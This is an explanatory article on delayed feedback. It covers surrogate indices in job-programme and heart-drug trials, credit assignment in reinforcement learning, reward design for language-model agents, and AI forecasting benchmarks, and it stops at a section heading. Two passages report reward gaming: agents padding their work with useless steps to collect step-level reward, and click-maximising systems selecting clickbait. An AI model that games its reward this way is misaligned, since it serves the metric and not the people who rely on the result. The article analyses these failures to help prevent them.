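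Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, whose long-term effect they already knew. They treated Riverside as the new programme, with 4,405 people in the programme group and 1,040 in the comparison group, and used the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older data. Over nine years (36 quarters), the Riverside programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The table shows what an analyst would have estimated from shorter periods, either by treating the early effect as the long-term effect or by using the index.

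| Quarters of results used | Early effect at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index gave an estimate very close to the nine-year effect, while the effect observed by then was almost twice as large. The observed effect took more than six years to come within two standard errors of the nine-year effect. The index's standard error was also about 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the actual nine-year outcome, because the index leaves out changes in later employment that are unrelated to the early results.

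With only one quarter of results, though, the index did worse than the face-value estimate, and an analyst at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough. Nobody could have built this index in 1990 anyway, because the other three counties ran GAIN at the same time as Riverside. A real forecast would have needed nine years of data on people who had looked for work in the job market of about 1980. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a public library of indexes that have passed tests like this one, so that later programmes can use them straight away.

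Technology companies have a similar problem because most of their experiments last two weeks or less. Some use what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For Riverside at six quarters, the right factor would have been about 0.55, but finding it would have required long-term results from a similar programme.

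### What has to be true for the index to work

Randomisation ensures that the programme and comparison groups are alike. The index then depends on two further assumptions.

- Surrogacy: once the early outcomes and people's backgrounds are known, whether someone took part in the programme gives no more information about the late outcome. Any effect of the programme has to show up in the early measures.
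- Comparability: people with the same early outcomes and backgrounds have the same late outcomes, on average, in the older records as in the new trial.

Neither assumption can be tested with data from the two samples until the late outcomes arrive. Athey and colleagues could test both because they had the full nine years of data for Riverside. With one quarter of results, the surrogacy assumption clearly failed, since participants' later employment was 5.2 points higher than their early results implied. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which chance could easily explain.

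The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters of early results. Over the nine years, the employment rate of Riverside residents was about 1.1 percentage points lower than that of people elsewhere with the same early results, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The index still gave a good estimate, probably because an error that is the same for everyone cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's. Errors that are larger for people with good early results would not cancel.

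Most of the index's apparent precision comes from these assumptions. Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of effects that the six-quarter data would allow without them. If surrogacy might fail to any degree, the effect could be anything from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If only comparability might fail, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

Surrogacy can fail even when the programme works entirely through the early outcomes. If reliable people tend to find jobs early and keep them, early employment predicts long-term employment partly because it identifies reliable people. A programme that gets everyone into jobs early doesn't make them more reliable, so the index will overestimate its effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme form of this, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases customers'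 short-term engagement but makes fewer of them stay in the long run.

### Heart drugs that improved the early measure and killed patients

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and in the 1980s doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the overall risk of death at 2.5 times the placebo group's (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

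A surrogate index that used extra heartbeats would have predicted fewer deaths. Even if the older records were right that patients with fewer extra beats live longer, the drugs also affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, mention one suspected mechanism, which is that the drugs slowed the electrical signal through the heart, making it easier for the signal to travel in a circle and set off a dangerous rhythm. They also describe a later trial, SWORD, of a drug that acts on the heart differently and should in theory have prevented such rhythms. Researchers stopped the trial early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

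More records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. An additional early measure might have, if it captured the harmful effect, but somebody would have had to think of it. CAST found the harm because it randomised the treatment and counted deaths.

Doctors may also have applied the trial's result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended it from people who had survived a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. This is also a comparability problem, and it can keep patients from getting a useful drug.

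An automated system that chooses treatments by their effect on a surrogate makes this kind of failure more likely. If it compares hundreds of treatments, it will favour the ones that change the early measure most, including any that do so without helping the patient. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict sales well as long as advertisements are informative, but a system that maximises clicks will select clickbait. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website makes the system less likely to do so.

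An index can still support automated choices if it is used carefully. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose a targeting policy for a business that cared about revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the business eventually received. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the business was already doing.

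### Many decisions and one late result

GAIN and CAST each tested a single decision, whether to give someone the programme or the drug. Many automated systems make a long series of decisions before any result arrives. For example, a system might advise a job-seeker once a week for ten years and get feedback only at the end, on how the person's career turned out. It would then have to work out which of about 500 pieces of advice made a difference, which is called the credit assignment problem.

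Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such problems, trains a system to choose actions that lead to high reward. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The total reward from a given moment onwards is the return, and later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its value, or about 0.66%. The advice system would therefore rank a reward of 1 now above a reward of 100 in ten years. With γ = 0.999, the later reward would keep about 61% of its value. Outcome data can't determine the right γ, because it depends on a value judgement about how much a good job in ten years matters compared with one next month.

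Monte Carlo learning is one of the two main ways systems can learn about late rewards. It waits until the end of each run, records the return that followed each decision, and averages over many runs. These averages have no systematic error, but everything else that happened in the run adds noise. Suppose one piece of advice improves the final result by 1 point, and each of the run's 500 weeks adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The final result then has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. To detect the 1-point improvement at two standard errors, the system needs about 4,000 runs with the advice and 4,000 without it. If it could measure that week's result alone, it would need only eight of each.

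Temporal-difference learning uses successive estimates instead. The system keeps an estimate, V, of the return it expects from each situation, and corrects it after every step:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The learning rate α controls the size of the correction. If an interview offer raises a client's estimated chance of a good career from 30% to 50%, the system can credit the latest advice immediately. V serves much the same purpose as a surrogate index and has a similar weakness, because the system learns from its own estimates, which start out wrong. In the simplest version, the first completed run corrects only the estimate for the final step, the second also corrects the estimate for the step before it, and so on. The estimate for the first week doesn't change until the five-hundredth run.

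*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to remove its systematic error can grow exponentially with the delay. In Monte Carlo learning, it proves, the number of estimates that a delayed reward makes noisier can also grow exponentially. Many practical methods mix the two approaches, accepting some systematic error in exchange for less noise.

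Simulated environments, such as games or simulated companies, can supply thousands of runs quickly, whereas an employment office would have to wait ten years for each batch of results.

### Judging a new policy from old records

An office could try to avoid the wait by searching its records for past clients whose human advisers happened to give exactly the advice the new system would have given, and checking how those clients fared. But such clients become very rare as the number of decisions grows.

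Suppose there are two options at each step and the old advisers chose between them at random. After one step, half of the records match the new policy. After 10 steps one record in 1,024 matches, and after 20 steps about one in a million. Even if the old advisers agreed with the new policy 90% of the time, about 0.5% of records would match for all of the first 50 steps, and about 0.003% for 100. Statisticians give the matching records extra weight to represent everyone else, so the whole estimate may depend on what happened to a handful of people. They can reduce the noise by using a model to fill in what would have happened to the others, but the estimate then depends on how accurate the model is.

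The records may also leave out the reasons for the advisers' choices. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, proves that this can hide even whether an action helps or harms. Suppose advisers send half their clients on a course and half straight to work, and everyone finds a job. Perhaps the course would have suited all the clients, and those who took it would have failed without it, in which case it raises the average success rate by 50 points. Or perhaps going straight to work would have suited all of them, and those who did so would have failed on the course, in which case the course lowers the rate by 50 points. The records would be identical in both cases. The same difficulty arises with judges who know something that isn't in the file, but here it can arise at every step.

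### When delay only slows learning

Delay does much less damage when each decision stands alone. Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

Suppose an agency can send each client on one of two courses. One leads to a job for 60% of clients and the other for 50%, but the agency learns each client's result only after it has placed another 1,000 clients. If it splits the first 1,000 evenly, 500 take the worse course, and about 50 fewer people find jobs than if everyone had taken the better one. After that, the agency can learn almost as well as it would have without the delay. The total loss is roughly the same whether it goes on to serve 10,000 people or a million, so the loss per client becomes negligible as the number of clients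 grows.

This depends on the success rates staying the same. If the two courses swap places every 800 clients because local employers keep changing, results that are 1,000 clients old will usually favour the course that is now worse. If outcomes can change in any way, the extra loss from delay can keep growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the product of the delay and the number of decisions.

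Delay is also worse when good and bad results arrive at different speeds. Suppose 40% of the people on a short course find a job within a month and the rest never do, while 60% of those on a long course find one after a year. An agency that counts everyone without a job as a failure will switch to the short course after two months. It may then send so few people on the long course that it never discovers the mistake. GAIN's work-first programmes had this kind of early advantage over training. The agency can avoid the mistake by waiting a year before counting any client's result.

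### RUDDER and redistributed reward

RUDDER, from 2018, is an early attempt to solve the credit assignment problem by moving a late reward back to the steps that contributed to it. It trains a neural network on completed runs to predict the final return at every step, then gives each step the change in that prediction as its reward. If the predicted return rises from 20 to 70 after one action and falls to 60 after another, the first action receives +50 and the second −10.

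A correction at the end makes the redistributed rewards add up to the real return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore stays the same, even if the network assigns credit badly. Poor credit assignment only slows learning. This guarantee doesn't apply when a surrogate replaces the final result, as extra heartbeats would have done in CAST.

In one test, a simulated agent had to walk up to a time bomb and defuse it. Each step towards the bomb brought a small penalty and each step away a small reward. The large reward for defusing it came only at the end, and only half the time. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb much faster than the older methods, and its lead grew as the delay got longer. Its results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. In training on 200 million frames of each game, it learned faster than a standard method on 32 of them and finished with a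 higher average score on 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays.

RUDDER makes better use of late results, but it needs completed runs, so it doesn't shorten the wait for them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very long sequences and can reward irrelevant steps. Later methods divide the reward in different ways. One, described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), spreads it evenly over all the steps.

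### Step-level rewards for language-model agents

The problem has become more pressing since companies began training language models as agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out long tasks. Zhang's survey includes 56 methods for assigning credit in language models and runs to the end of July 2026. In one setup it describes, agents repairing software took about 64 turns per task and read or produced about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

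A common training method called GRPO runs the same task several times and compares the results:

credit for a run = its reward − the average reward of the group

Every token in a run receives the same credit. If two of eight runs succeed, each token in the successful runs gets +0.75 and each token in the failed ones gets −0.25. An agent that makes one fatal mistake on its third turn and then does 60 things well is penalised as much for each of those 60 as for the mistake. Zhang reports that agents trained this way can fall into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

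Rewards given only at the end of a task also become very rare as tasks get longer. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each part of a task and is rewarded only for completing them all, it will succeed about 11% of the time with 10 parts, but only once in 70,000 attempts with 50. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows that the useful signal in training shrinks exponentially with the number of parts. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent needed more than 12 million attempts to succeed once.

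The obvious remedy is a step-level reward, which gives the agent credit for partial progress. But an agent may then get more reward by collecting intermediate points without finishing than by taking a shortcut to the answer. Fu and colleagues avoid this by giving any run that reaches the goal full credit for all the intermediate points. Their agents improved on very hard mathematics problems where agents rewarded only for the final answer made no progress. However, the intermediate points come from a worked solution to each problem, and no such solution exists for a particular job-seeker's career.

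Other recent methods need less help.

- *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link its final response to earlier text, to estimate which steps mattered. It improved results throughout training on ScienceWorld, a simulated environment, with 29.9% fewer interactions.
- CARL (2025), one of the methods in Zhang's survey, concentrates on the points where the agent is least certain what to do. It matched ordinary training with 72% fewer updates.
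- AgentPRM (2025), also in the survey, learns from successive estimates and needed about an eighth as much data as a version that learned from final results.
- *TRACE* (2026) rewards the tool calls that bring an agent closer to a verified answer. Its agents started improving earlier and learned faster, without a separate model to judge each step.

These figures suggest that better credit assignment can substantially reduce the number of runs an agent needs. They don't show which method is best, because they come from different tasks and comparisons.

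Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, found that step-level methods can also mislead when there are few runs, by giving too much credit to rare actions that happened to precede a success. For example, an action that succeeded on its only try has a better record than one that worked 15 times out of 20. Their method shrinks estimates that rest on only a few attempts.

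Agents can exploit step-level rewards as well. A model that earns points for every correct-looking step can raise its total by adding safe but useless steps. This improves the surrogate without improving the result, much as clickbait does for the advertiser. PURE (2025), another method in the survey, scores a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum, so padding no longer helps.

According to Zhang, measuring an action's effect directly requires saving the exact state of the environment before the action, running the task onwards from there with that action and with an alternative, and comparing the average results. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar with simulated conversations, returning to an earlier point and playing out what follows each response. Looking two turns ahead worked best, because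 looking less far ahead missed delayed effects on the user and looking further added noise from later responses.

An employment office cannot return a job-seeker to an earlier week and try different advice. It could randomise one piece of advice among many similar clients, which would give the same comparison on average, but it would still have to wait years for the results or rely on a surrogate index.

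## Forecasting world events, where answers are clear but late

The main defect in feedback on political forecasts is delay. A forecast can take as long to check as advice about someone's career, but people rarely dispute the result, such as whether a government fell by the end of the year. The forecast seldom changes the event, and the outcome can be seen whatever anyone decided earlier.

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made Tetlock wonder what "expert" meant. Tetlock asked 284 experts to put probabilities on future events, collected more than 80,000 estimates over about two decades, and published the results in 2005. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules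 such as assuming that a trend will continue.

In 2009, Kahneman and Klein blamed the task more than the experts. They argued that large historical developments are too complex to predict, and that long-term political forecasting, like picking individual stocks, is work with almost no validity.

### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they named the most accurate 2% of their volunteers superforecasters. Most of these people stayed well above average the following year, which would not have happened if they had merely been lucky. In the project's randomised trials, teams consistently beat individuals.

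So some people can forecast politics over months. This doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein, who were writing about much longer periods.

### The Brier score

Tournaments need a way to score probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and results:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold, 30% that a minister will resign and 10% that a bank will fail. The ceasefire holds, the minister resigns and the bank survives. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.18. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

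Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the ceasefire has an 80% chance can expect to score 0.16 by saying 80%, 0.20 by saying 100%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an 80% forecast was sound, because a ceasefire with an 80% chance of holding will still collapse one time in five. Telling good forecasters apart takes many questions. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from one question to the next, a true average gap of 0.02 takes about 225 questions to reach two standard errors. A political analyst who makes three big predictions a year would need 75 years to make that many.

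### AI systems against the best humans

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses about 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in. Half the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from statistics. One asks whether there will be more riots than usual in the Philippines. The others are "market" questions, which come from sites where people bet on or forecast events. One of these asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would leave at least 100 uniformed personnel dead or wounded, with at least one death, within four months.

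In October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who reported these figures in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, extrapolated the trend and expected the models to match superforecasters in November 2026.

It happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.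 A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with professionals more directly. It gives the same questions at the same time to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

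| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap of 0.26 points a question could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The best professionals still have an edge, since four of them beat every individual bot. In spring, Metaculus reported that the professionals had done better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger.

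Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he wrote that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament that August. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

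### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the institute compared 2026 systems with forecasts that people made in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are part of what makes them good. The systems and the superforecasters also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute accepts grows less reliable with time. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

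The Metaculus tournaments largely answer this objection, because they compare bots with current professionals on the same questions. Good Judgment cited those tournaments in July as evidence that people still led "by a large margin". That was true up to 2025, but the margin disappeared in the two 2026 seasons.

Another complaint is that the systems copy market prices. Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared all 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were clearly less accurate. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat it, by about 0.02 Brier points each. With 527 tests, either lead could be luck, although both entries had attracted attention before Dominus tested them.

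The superforecasters saw the prices too, so copying doesn't explain how a machine caught up with them. But parity means less here because both sides started from a good forecast and improved it slightly. ForecastBench's own basic models, which have no access to news, show how much the starting point can matter. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

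Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market, and superforecasters did better than both. But the AI relied heavily on market prices, and a firm that wants to know whether its own supplier will go bankrupt has no such price to start from. The test also covered only one topic, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result. Profits from betting against the market would be stronger evidence that AI systems forecast well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

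For long-delayed decisions, the most important objection is that the evidence comes mostly from short-range forecasts. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but few of the long-range ones have answers yet, so they contribute little to the scores, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. All the scored questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May. These results therefore show parity only over weeks and months.

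### Learning from questions that already have answers

Developers can get feedback without waiting for future events by backtesting a system. They pick a past date, restrict the system to what people knew then, ask it about events that have happened since, and score its answers straight away. They can also train a system on the same questions, rewarding it for accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review that draws on 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the company Mantic trained an openly available model in this way and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8.

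Backtesting a system on questions that have already been resolved removes the delay, but the test is valid only if the system doesn't already have the answers. Search engines are one source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each of 393 Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the opening date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

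Some pages had changed since publication, such as a 2017 missile database that listed launches up to 2023. Other old pages had new headlines in a sidebar, and some pages carried the wrong date. An omission could also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

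El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model answer 93 yes-or-no questions whose answers the search had found, and varied which pages the model could read.

| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong hints or the answer | 0.108 |

Without leaks, this model was hardly better than someone who always says 50%. With them, it looked like a skilled forecaster.

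Developers can filter the results again. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses four layers of protection, including a language model that looks for leaks and a block on the sites that announce the answers. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 sampled search results (1.37%) still stated some later fact after filtering. If leaks were spread at random, a system that read 100 such results for a question would meet at least one leak about 75% of the time, though many leaks would have nothing to do with the question.

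Date filters on search results can't remove all later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19. The pages may all be old, but the search engine's ranking of them reflects later events.

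A model's training data can also leak answers. Companies publish a cutoff date for that data, but they mean it as a guide for users, and some later information may get in. Telling a model to ignore information from its training doesn't work well either.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled yet. In one published set of test questions, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

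Even without leaks, a good backtest can favour overconfident systems. Suppose 50 questions all depend on who wins a toss-up election. A well-calibrated system assigns 50% to every question and scores 0.25, where lower is better. An overconfident system picks a winner and answers every question with certainty, so it scores either 0 or 1. Its average score is worse, at 0.5, but half the time it ranks first. A developer who tests many systems on the same period and keeps the best may therefore choose one that was overconfident and lucky.

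*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter backtest. It replays questions from the betting site Polymarket, choosing a date for each before the outcome could have entered the model's training data, and lets the model read only earlier posts from a fixed copy of the discussion site Reddit. It also compares the model's forecast with the market's price on that date. The fixed copy prevents pages from changing after the event, but it gives the model much less to read than it would have in real use. Live tournaments like ForecastBench remain the safest check, but their results have to wait until the events are decided.

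### Longer horizons

Backtesting helps little with forecasts ten years ahead. It would require a model that knew nothing after 2016, but today's models have read about most of what has happened since. Training a model only on older text would avoid this leak but produce a different and probably weaker forecaster. Paleka and colleagues add that putting training questions in date order stops early answers from giving away later ones, but doesn't teach a model to predict the distant future.

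In Tetlock's original study, human experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, on things that change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range forecasting is therefore not hopeless on every question, but it took 25 years to find this out.

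A larger study covered about a million forecasts and betting contracts, with horizons from hours to years. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

An organisation might estimate accuracy on long-term questions from accuracy on short-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute was able to try this after a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts discussed dangers to humanity. The typical expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the typical superforecaster at 1%. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally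 accurate. Their short-term record therefore gives no reason to prefer either figure for 2100.

### The repeated underestimates of AI progress

Forecasters have done unusually badly on AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did better but also underestimated it.

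- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, it seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Earlier that summer, according to Alexander, top forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%.
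- Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to reach 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The figure was already $100 billion in July.

Predictions about the wider economy were more accurate, since most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. They aren't necessarily the best guides to the next few years, because anyone inclined to predict fast progress would have looked accurate during a period of fast progress.

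These mistakes may not be independent, so a long list of them may offer only a few separate lessons. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same was likely to underestimate growth in both test scores and revenue.

A habit of favouring the status quo may have contributed. Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions about whether a minister will resign this month, but it pushes every forecast in the wrong direction in a field that is speeding up. A system trained on thousands of ordinary questions will have learned the habit well.

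### Forecasts that begin with "if"

People making decisions usually want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the government raises taxes. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

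Feedback is scarcer here because a conditional forecast has an answer only if its condition comes true. Suppose a ministry asks a system to forecast the effects of 100 possible policies and adopts ten. It will never learn whether the other 90 forecasts were accurate. The ten it can check are also unlikely to be typical, since the ministry will tend to choose the policies with the most promising forecasts. This is the selective labels problem that courts face with defendants they keep in jail.

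Even with a perfect conditional forecast, a decision-maker may not know what to do. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 US elections. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad whoever wins.

Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is bad at the time of the election. In a bad economy the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and in a good one 40%. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. Then:

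P(bad in 2027 | Democrats win) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 53%

P(bad in 2027 | Republicans win) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 33%

Both forecasts are correct, and no other forecasts based on the winner alone would get a better Brier score on average. Yet the winner makes no difference to the economy. A causal forecast asks what would happen if someone fixed the result of the election and left everything else as it was. Statisticians write this with the word "do":

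P(bad in 2027 | do(Democrats win)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%

The figure for the Republicans is the same. A system that learns only from outcomes and Brier scores will learn to output 53% and 33%. A voter who treated those numbers as advice would be misled, even though the system is an excellent forecaster.

Forecasters can get closer to the causal answer by asking separately about each set of circumstances. In the example, they would forecast the 2027 economy for each winner after a good 2026 and after a bad one, and find that the winner made no difference in either case. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would produce 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask a human team to forecast them all, but an AI system would need only some computing to do it. At least one company does something like this, although Alexander notes that nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the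 list omits an important circumstance, and no result would reveal the omission, because each election happens only once.

### Replaying a strategy game

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing systems in a world that can be replayed. They are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build up rival nations over thousands of years. The researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point as often as they like.

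For example, researchers could save a game at the moment one nation is deciding whether to attack another, then play 1,000 continuations with the attack and 1,000 without it. If the second nation collapses in 60% of the first set and 45% of the second, the attack raises the chance of collapse by 15 points, with a standard error of about two. A system that predicted 14 points would have done well, while a prediction of 40 would be far off. Researchers can also use the replays to measure the probability of an outcome, so they can check a 60% forecast from a single situation, which they can't do with a real event because it gives only a yes or a no.

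The researchers can measure how much accuracy a system loses between ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same games. They have not yet published results. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the loss between question types should be different there. It might be, because a game has fixed rules and a known list of things that can matter, while a list of circumstances for a real election can always leave something out.

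Randomised trials would allow a partial check outside the game. They also measure causal effects, such as the effect of a job programme like GAIN, so researchers could ask a system to predict their results before anyone knows them.

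## Running a company, where results are late and noisy

Researchers can compare people in a job programme with a control group, but a manager has only one company and can't see how the same year would have gone under a different decision. Suppose a software firm cuts its customer support budget in January and saves $50,000 a month. Profits rise immediately, but customers who waited weeks for help leave when their annual contracts run out in the autumn. By then a rival has launched a better product and the economy has slowed, so the manager can't tell how much of the fall in revenue came from the cut.

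This is the credit assignment problem with very little data, since a firm may make only a dozen decisions of that size a year. Lessons also go out of date as customers and rivals change. Researchers have tested AI systems on such work in simulated companies, which they can run repeatedly.

### A simulated software company

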